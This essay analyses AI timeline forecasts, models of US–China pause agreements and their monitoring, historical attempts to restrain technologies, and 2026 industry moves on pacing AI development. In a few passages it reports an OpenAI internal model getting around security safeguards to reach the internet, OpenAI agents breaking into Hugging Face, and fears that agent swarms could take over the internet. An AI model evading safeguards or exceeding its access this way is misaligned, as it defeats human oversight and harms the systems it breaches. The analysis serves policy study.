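METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model for its complexity. Changing just one of that model's 33 parameters, which governs whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August, Lifland and colleagues added a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up software engineers instead of using task length, and they now prefer it.

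METR's simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's model has eight parameters and still gives a median of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. This suggests that the forecast doesn't depend on the larger model's details. But METR's model leaves out superhuman research taste, so it can't be used to test the AI Futures Project's account of what happens after automation, when much of the simulated delay builds up. Kokotajlo, who helped to build the larger model, trusts it less for takeoff speed than for timelines.

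Some of these errors affect the dates much more than the delays. If the model puts the automated coder a year too early, it does so both with and without the waiting period, so most of the error cancels in the difference between the two dates. An error in how strongly AI speeds up research doesn't cancel, because a waiting period works only by weakening that effect. The model did badly on this in 2026, when it assigned a very low probability to the acceleration that METR then reported at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about why.

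The model also leaves out automated chip design and production, and the effects of AI on the wider economy. Both could make a late takeoff faster than the simulations show. The results give little indication of how companies would adapt. Researchers who had to wait for a new model might plan their most demanding work for the day the wait ended, which would shorten the delay.

The cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration also affects which rule would work better. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR's figure of 80% overstates AI's role, because a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more compute for their experiments. Once this extra compute is counted, AI's share falls below half. If so, researchers would keep much of their new speed even with an older model, and a waiting period would gain less than the simulations suggest.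 A cap would gain more, because it restricts the compute that drove the rest of the acceleration.

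## Models of rivals and of agreements to pause

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The six-month estimate may be too short, because a rival that learns by copying the leader has less to copy once the leader stops.

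### Catching up by copying

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to his takeoff model. This follower makes progress through its own research, at speed *a*, and through diffusion, which is whatever it learns from the leader. It might read published methods, steal a model, or use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after *T* months:

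*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*/*a*

Here *u* measures copying relative to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. A follower that had been keeping pace without copying would need exactly as long as the leader's raw lead to catch up. One that relied on copying would move quickly at first and then slow down, because it would have to cover the last part of the gap through its own research.

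Gan assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. From these figures he calculates that diffusion must supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The 81% therefore depends on a forecaster's judgment that catching up takes 12 months. In a simpler version of the calculation, which also assumes 12 months, the required share is 94% if the raw lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

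There is some evidence that Chinese labs copy American models heavily. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) discusses reports of covert distillation and presents them as reassuring, since a lab that has to distil American models is unlikely to leapfrog them. But it also cites a report that US officials believe the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, probably in breach of export controls. This is less reassuring for a leader that pauses, because a rival gains less from distillation once the leader's models stop improving, but can keep using chips to speed up its own research.

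A leader that slows down without stopping keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is so slow that the leader needs to spend only 0.86% of its computing power on capability research to stay ahead. If it spends 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Just above the threshold, the leader stays ahead but has almost no time to react to a surprise. The leader can also gain time by improving its security or restricting chip exports. A 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time.

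### Whether an American slowdown also slows China

If copying matters this much, slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Daniel Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same (interview summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

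The opposing argument is that the lead still shrinks during an American pause, because a follower that gets four fifths of its progress from the leader slows down a great deal but doesn't stop. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Even if copying doubles the six months, a unilateral pause is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks are needed.

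A domestic rule can also raise the risk for the whole world. The table shows Gan's estimates of the chance that either country causes a catastrophe if the leader adopts a rule and the follower races.

| What the leader does | First country to finish ends the danger | Follower carries on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
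| Limits capability research to 5% of computing power and puts 25% into safety | 41% | 86% |
| Adopts a waiting period for new models | 87% | 97% |
| Adopts a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |

Waiting periods and risk ceilings lower the danger from the leader's own models. But in the first column they do worse than racing, because they slow development mostly near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up and develop dangerous models of its own. A pause at the beginning avoids this problem.

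The first column makes the strong assumption that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both, for example through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, a year's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. If the follower also adopted half of the leader's progress in safety, the risk after the pause would be 47%. So the claim that domestic pacing slows China is a good answer to the fear of being overtaken within a few months, but not to the danger from China's own AI, unless the United States also shares what it learns about safety.

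### An agreement that runs out of time

An agreement to pause together adds very little if the pause is short. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, compared with 29% if the leader pauses alone. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. A 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% risk, or 79% if the first country to finish doesn't end the danger from the other.

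Both countries would be tempted to cheat. If the follower secretly restarts its research, the leader has to discover this and restart its own program before the follower overtakes it. The leader's response window is therefore the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. If the leader can restart immediately, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later progresses faster.

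| Month of the pause in which the follower cheats | Months until it catches up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would have been fast enough at the start but would be far too slow after two years, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other cheats. If cheating is discovered in time, both countries race. Cheating is therefore no better than complying once the chance of discovery within the window reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

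A shorter window requires more frequent discoveries to reach the same 32%, which makes monitoring more expensive. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's price, that is enough only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay to keep the agreement.

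| Change to the example | Shortest workable catch-up time | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 5.44 months | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never starts |

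Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous, so each country has more to lose by cheating. The calculation ends at month 31.8, but this doesn't mean the agreement fails then. Gan assumes a planned pause of 36 months, and by month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheating country could catch up.

A 32% chance of discovery deters a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but a government may still find it too low to accept, because a cheat would go undetected 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost more than three times what either country gains from the agreement.

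Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence for some of the values behind the payoffs, so the exact dates mean little. The dates also change a good deal under other assumptions. If he uses his takeoff model's estimate that a race carries an 80% risk, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is workable only from then until month 10.4. The example also treats being overtaken temporarily as a decisive defeat. In Gan's calibration, however, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first.

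The general result is more reliable than the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause and either side can use them to cheat, the other side has less and less time to respond, and a fixed monitoring budget eventually becomes too small.

### The same agreement in a slower takeoff

In an appendix, Gan repeats the calculation for a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed, twice as long as in the main version.

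| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time after two years of pause | 5.74 months | 5.80 months |
| Agreement lasts until | Month 18.9 | Month 19.1 |
| Risk if both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Risk after both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Risk after both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Risk after the best pause by the leader alone | 29% | 49% |

The agreement lasts almost exactly as long in the slower takeoff. Gan keeps the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the growth of computing power the same in both versions, and those inputs largely determine how fast the window closes, so the result doesn't show that takeoff speed is irrelevant to a real agreement.

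With equal safety research, the agreement in the slow version lasts until month 31.7, which is again where the calculation for a three-year pause ends. If the planned pause is six years, the agreement fails in month 27.8, only a little later than in the faster takeoff, where it fails in month 25.5.

The benefit of pausing changes most. The same three-year pause leaves more than four times as much risk in the slow takeoff. The follower, which does less safety research, accounts for 8.9 of the remaining 10.3 percentage points of risk, so equal safety research would cut the total to 1.5%. The best time for the leader to pause alone also moves from the first month of takeoff to about the fifteenth.

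Gan starts counting at automated coding, so the length of the timeline affects his clock only by changing four inputs: how far behind China is, how much it copies, how fast chips accumulate, and what monitoring costs.

### Plan A: keep the chips and watch them

Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would require an agreement lasting more than a decade. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035, when AI is at the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement.

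The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible while only a few companies design and make them. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the planners estimate this would account for 98.5% of chips, and that the monitoring technology is one to two years from ready. Kokotajlo expects the technology to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Companies would publish all their AI research, and both countries would raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same rate until the pause.

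Computing power would keep growing under Plan A. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* puts the growth at about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion might take a day.

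Growth in computing power slows after 2033, to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year. At the middle of that range, computing power would grow about tenfold over the five years of the pause. In Gan's main example, the agreement fails once computing power has grown about ninefold, so by this rough comparison Plan A's pause would run close to the limit.

But in Gan's main example the follower is six months behind, while Plan A deliberately lets rivals catch up. Plan A also pauses at the end of takeoff, when AI research on the same chips runs ten times as fast in Gan's model as it did at the beginning. If a secret project could reach superintelligence in a week, as Forethought fears, monitoring would have to be about 30 times cheaper than Gan assumes for the agreement to hold.

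Inspections offset part of this. Gan assumes that a country that cheats can use its whole research program, but under Plan A it would have only the chips it had hidden. In his model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a project with 1.5% of a country's chips would work at about 12% of full speed. Plan A estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The more serious danger is that a government expels the inspectors and openly uses all its resources.

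The planners propose mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending them permission to run. Kokotajlo wants any new data centres to be lost if the deal collapses, so that a race would restart from roughly where it had stopped.

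Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threatened retaliation. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between racing and retaliating in a way that destroyed both countries' data centres. To prevent rapid rebuilding, it would also have to destroy the chip factories and the robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Retaliation might also leave China weaker relative to the United States, because the older chips each country keeps in storage mean that China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. The threat is credible only if leaders remain convinced for more than a decade that a fast intelligence explosion would be intolerable.

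Forethought therefore leans towards starting instead with a ban on new chips and chip factories, while companies improve their software slowly. This would leave less computing power for a race if the deal failed. However, better software leaks more easily to secret projects, and it may produce models whose reasoning people can't read, whereas with more chips developers can use large models that reason in plain language. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. Its best argument for limiting chips first is that governments could add chips later much more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them.

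Plan A gives a 5 to 20% chance that anything like the plan it describes will happen. If it did, Kokotajlo would still put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### A halt that could last decades

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop AI development much earlier than Plan A, before AI can automate AI research, and keep it stopped for as long as safety requires. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Companies had already exceeded the higher limit by early 2025, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

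Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that these chips were running existing models, not training new ones. Like Plan A, the agreement would track new chips without capping the total.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues differs most from Plan A in its treatment of research. Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, while Scher and colleagues would prohibit any research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They would do so because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer,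 the design behind today's language models, alone equaled about two years of ordinary improvement.

A research ban is hard to verify because new ideas can't be detected through electricity use. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people who could do the banned research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. That might work while the field is small, but it would probably be harder after another decade of training AI researchers.

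Gan's result is a serious problem for a halt of this length. If the number of chips in monitored facilities kept growing for decades, a government that seized its own facilities could break out faster each year. Scher and colleagues concede that leaving the chips in place may make the breakout time too short. Decommissioning the chips and their supply chain would force a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding before it could train a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in place as a political compromise, but that choice would suit a shorter halt better.

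Plan A prefers to finish within a decade or two. According to Astral Codex Ten, it expects any deal to weaken over time, as arms control agreements have, and the concern is what the hidden 1.5% of chips could do by then. Plan A also expects better chips and algorithms to let small laboratories do dangerous training, and even ordinary consumer electronics could become a problem. If production of consumer chips looked likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests limiting it with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that nobody can use them to train AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

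### More time to agree, and more rivals

A longer timeline helps most with verification. If the monitoring technology is one to two years away, a deal in 2027 could not use it, but a deal in 2032 could use a tested version. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last at least a year longer. More time might also help with restricting chips. Toby Ord told Wiblin that if the worry is accumulating computing power, restrictions could extend to the handful of companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment. Growth in computing power may slow in the 2030s even without restrictions, which would allow a pause to last longer.

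But those years would also let China build its own chips and narrow the gap. If China were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the United States and no longer needed to copy, Gan calculates that it could catch up with a paused America in 4.4 months instead of 12. At his baseline price for monitoring, no agreement could begin. At half that price, one could begin, but by his formula it would last only about five months. The price would have to fall to about a quarter of the baseline for the agreement to last roughly as long as in his main example. So a longer timeline helps only if monitoring gets cheaper fast enough to offset China's progress.

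If the two countries are completely equal, whether an agreement is possible and how long it lasts depend on how long a head start must be to be decisive. With Gan's payoffs and prices, an agreement is impossible if a six-month head start is enough, and lasts about a year if the head start must be 12 months.

More countries would further complicate an agreement. Scher and colleagues expect chips to spread and supply chains to become less concentrated the longer an agreement takes, and they fear that governments will build large secret facilities, which probably don't exist today. Forethought points out that if Europe reached the frontier, its data centres would have to be within reach of both the United States and China. Each would then have to trust the other to act if Europe broke the deal.

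China's willingness to sign may also change with the balance of power. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might welcome an enforced tie now, because it is losing the race. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States will have to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. These views are compatible, but together they describe a bargain that requires the United States to give up its lead while it still has one. Scher and colleagues list this as a drawback of their plan. If the United States waits until its lead is gone, it will have less to give up but also less leverage over China, and if China had moved ahead, it would have its own reasons to refuse. Forethought worries that Plan A could help China to dominate if the deal broke down, because China would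 nearly have caught up in computing power and all algorithms would be public. It still expects the plan to reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

Ord is more hopeful about later negotiations, because he expects the danger to become visible to both governments. He also thinks racing for dominance is a poor alternative even for the country in front. If the United States came close to a system that could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to strike first. The risk of such a strike is a reason to make a deal whichever country is ahead, and that reason would grow stronger as AI came closer to having this capability.

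In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. A first agreement could be modest, for example a joint count of large data centres and shared tests of monitoring equipment. This would make sense on any timeline, because the United States would give up little of its lead and the work would begin to lower the cost of the monitoring that both governments would need before they could rely on a longer pause.

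## The record of attempts to slow a technology

In arguing for long-term work on restraint, Ord assumes that treaties, verification and public support take years to build. Four earlier attempts to restrain a technology partly support this assumption. A treaty on nuclear tests took nine years, and one on ozone-destroying chemicals took thirteen. But scientists halted some genetic experiments as soon as colleagues asked them to, and governments moved against human cloning within days. The campaign to slow AI is less than four years old, and the delays it has achieved are short and voluntary.

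| Technology | First call for restraint | First restraint | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | July 1974 | Voluntary moratorium, July 1974 | Conditions on US research funding, June 1976 |
| Nuclear tests | April 1954 | Informal moratorium, November 1958 | Treaty in force October 1963 |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | US ban on most aerosol uses, 1978 | Treaty signed September 1987, first limits July 1989 |
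| Human cloning | February 1997 | US funding ban, March 1997 | European treaty signed January 1998, in force March 2001 |

### Halts that came quickly

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the committee most, such as putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria. Berg later recalled that everyone complied. The moratorium lasted seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of funding in 1976, and relaxed them from 1979 as the risks came to look small.

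No inspectors enforced the 1974–75 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments, but biologists had little reason to cheat. Most of them depended on public grants and on publishing their results, so a forbidden experiment would have been hard to use. AI companies, by contrast, compete for revenue and keep their best methods secret. The biologists also had a manageable task for the seven-month pause, since they mainly had to agree on laboratory precautions such as sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria. Nobody knows what the equivalent precautions for superintelligence would be. The moratorium is evidence against the fear that a paused field never restarts, since scientists were making human insulin in bacteria by 1978.

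Governments acted fastest on human cloning. In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off too. When an English court ruled in November 2001 that existing law didn't cover cloned embryos, Parliament banned reproductive cloning 19 days later. Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

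But hardly anyone wanted to clone a person, and there was little money in it, so people gave up less by holding back than they would with AI. Even then, the worldwide treaty that France and Germany proposed in 2001 failed because governments couldn't agree whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the United Nations settled for a non-binding declaration. The same dispute kept the US Congress from passing a ban.

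The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also stopped nuclear testing quickly. They stopped in November 1958, about ten weeks after President Eisenhower proposed a halt, with no treaty or inspections. The halt lasted 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with almost no warning. It carried out dozens of tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but took nearly eight months to resume atmospheric tests, partly because President Kennedy hesitated. In 1962 he vowed never again to offer a moratorium without inspections.

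This is the closest precedent for the worries that progress held back by an AI pause may arrive all at once afterwards, and that the side that keeps its promise may be slow to restart. In Gan's main example, a rival that cheats at the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up. If the leader took eight months to restart, it would have only four months to discover the cheating. The comparison is imperfect because both sides already had enough weapons to deter an attack, and a few months' advantage in testing wasn't decisive, while a few months' advantage in superintelligence might be.

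### Treaties that took a decade

Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to nuclear tests in April 1954, a month after an American hydrogen bomb spread fallout over Pacific islanders and a Japanese fishing crew. Governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. The final negotiations in Moscow took less than two weeks but followed five years of argument about verification. In 1958, experts from both blocs had concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring stations could detect most explosions. Within months, new American data suggested that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

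The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests. Testing then moved underground and continued for decades. France and China didn't sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A treaty against all nuclear tests has been open for signature since 1996 but has never come into force.

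AI research is hard to monitor from outside, more like an underground nuclear test than an atmospheric one. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing. An early AI treaty might therefore cover only what rivals can already observe, such as the construction of data centres. Companies would then put more effort into whatever the treaty left out, such as better algorithms. The treaty would still delay AI development by some months, but by fewer than the number of restricted chips would suggest.

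The ozone treaty took longer, although the rivalry was commercial, not military. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosol uses four years later, but governments didn't sign the Montreal Protocol until 1987. By then a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Those companies were also developing substitutes, whereas no company is developing a harmless substitute for more capable AI.

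The Montreal Protocol began modestly, with a freeze on CFCs followed by a 50% cut over about a decade. Its members can vote for faster cuts in chemicals it already covers without every country ratifying the change. By 1992 they had agreed that richer countries would stop producing CFCs almost entirely by 1996. This is one of the more useful precedents for AI because it means a weak rule can be worth adopting if the people in charge can strengthen it quickly.

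The Montreal Protocol's monitoring would be far too slow for AI. Countries report their production, and scientists measure the chemicals in the atmosphere. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer could withstand six years of undetected cheating, but in Gan's example a country that cheated would overtake its rival within a year.

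Two shocks helped bring about the test ban. The American test of 1954 came more than nine years before the treaty, while the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came only ten months before it, when negotiators already knew what each side could verify. So Ord is probably right that visible danger makes leaders more willing to agree, but a shock seems to produce a treaty much faster if people have already done the technical work.

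The attempts that took nine and thirteen years were also ones that succeeded. The 1946 American plan to put nuclear energy under international control never became a treaty.

### From outsiders to insiders

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced a new AI company that July. The same month, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release, though none promised to slow down. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

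Amodei still thinks a six-month pause made little sense in 2023. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Even if he is right, governments could have used the time to work on verification, which doesn't require dangerous models. More than three years later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were still asking for that work to begin in earnest.

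The July 2026 statement had far more support inside the industry. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. But they asked for less than the 2023 signatories did. They asked for help with an international effort to develop tools for pacing, without committing anyone to use them. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge matters because a company that would slow down alongside its rivals has little reason to do so until it knows they would too.

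Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. That proved slightly too pessimistic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This delay came about three and a half years after the first prominent call for a pause.

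### The essays and what Anthropic did

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He hoped an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk, and he proposed a plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as banks do for their supervisors. Democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally they would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

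Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators. The chief executives of several rivals endorsed the essay within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax. The government's actions were less hostile. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry, and that the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed on a hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before the test ban. A hotline is one of the easiest agreements for rivals to reach because neither gives up any capability, so it is only weak evidence that a treaty will follow.

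The second essay, on 30 November, was more specific. Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would set capability thresholds that a company could pass only with matching improvements in safety. It would also impose the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. The agency's power to do so resembles the most successful feature of the Montreal Protocol. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but rejects the underlying assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable.

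Anthropic's own measures are smaller. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved pretraining of its next models from November to January at the earliest. It wants time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by then. It has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it is moving more than 100 people into alignment, security and safeguards work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier.

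Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Parekh notes that safety and security staff can use the new model during that time, before capability researchers get it. Häggström is unimpressed, and compares AI companies to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85. The AI Futures Project's simulations support him on the size of the delay, since they produce a delay of weeks, not the year or two that Amodei wants. But the measure is also a trial from which Anthropic will learn how to define a model that advances the frontier and how to keep it away from capability research. Legislators need to know both before they can write a longer waiting period into law.

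Whether the measures will last is less clear. Parekh says Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic has already given up a stronger promise, its 2023 policy of pausing if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, a decision that critics cited in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. The promise lasted about two and a half years and ended during the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Someone who expects a long timeline should therefore put little weight on what a company promises today about the 2030s. On a short timeline, a voluntary measure needs to last only a year or so, which is much easier to achieve.

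The measures don't seem to have alarmed investors. Parekh, citing Reuters, says Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay. This suggests that investors thought a six-week delay would cost the company little. It doesn't show that they welcomed the delay, because the shares had fallen the week before and the essay contained other news.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

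OpenAI responded the same day. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), under the same title, quotes their two principles. The limits would evolve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts data. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow.

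OpenAI's limits would require a company that honestly failed to demonstrate safeguards to stop, perhaps for years, so Downes's view that they amount to no limits is too strong. But like other rules based on safety cases, they don't guarantee any particular delay.

### Voters and the new Congress

Americans are more willing to slow AI than their government has been. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

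Support is already this broad without the mass unemployment that Ord expects to produce it. But it may not be deep, because the questions were about the pace of AI in general. People who dislike that pace might still oppose a rule that delayed a medicine or reduced the value of their retirement savings. Neither party has much credibility on AI either. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said they could trust neither.

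The November midterm elections made a federal law more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, as Parekh notes in a follow-up post. But Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Until his term ends in January 2029, Congress needs either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass a law. On a one-year timeline, Trump's view therefore matters more than the poll. On a ten-year timeline, at least two more presidential elections will take place before the deadline, and public opinion will have much more time to influence policy.

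### A rule that Congress could write

Even if Congress wanted to slow AI development, it would still have to decide what to forbid. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents can accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver. He distinguishes three approaches: limiting inputs such as computing power, requiring companies to meet safety standards before continuing, and limiting the speed of progress itself. He thinks lasting pacing would need all three in sequence.

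Limits on AI progress are harder to define than earlier limits on technology. A nuclear explosion is a distinct event, and the Montreal Protocol lists the chemicals it controls by name. AI progress has no agreed unit, and the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Leicht thinks companies could easily game limits on computing power, even though these are the easiest limits to measure and agree on. Human cloning was much easier to define than AI progress, yet a dispute about how far the ban should extend defeated both a proposed treaty and a proposed American law.

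Leicht nevertheless expects the government to try pacing soon. He thinks Congress and the executive branch could be willing to constrain AI with or without a deal with China, because America's lead is large enough and events are moving so fast. If nobody has prepared a good rule by then, he expects blunt ones, such as shutting down a laboratory or two, banning new models, or telling chief executives that recursive self-improvement is now illegal. This could happen within a year, so a slowdown may come even without preparation, though it may then be easy to evade or may collapse once the alarm fades.

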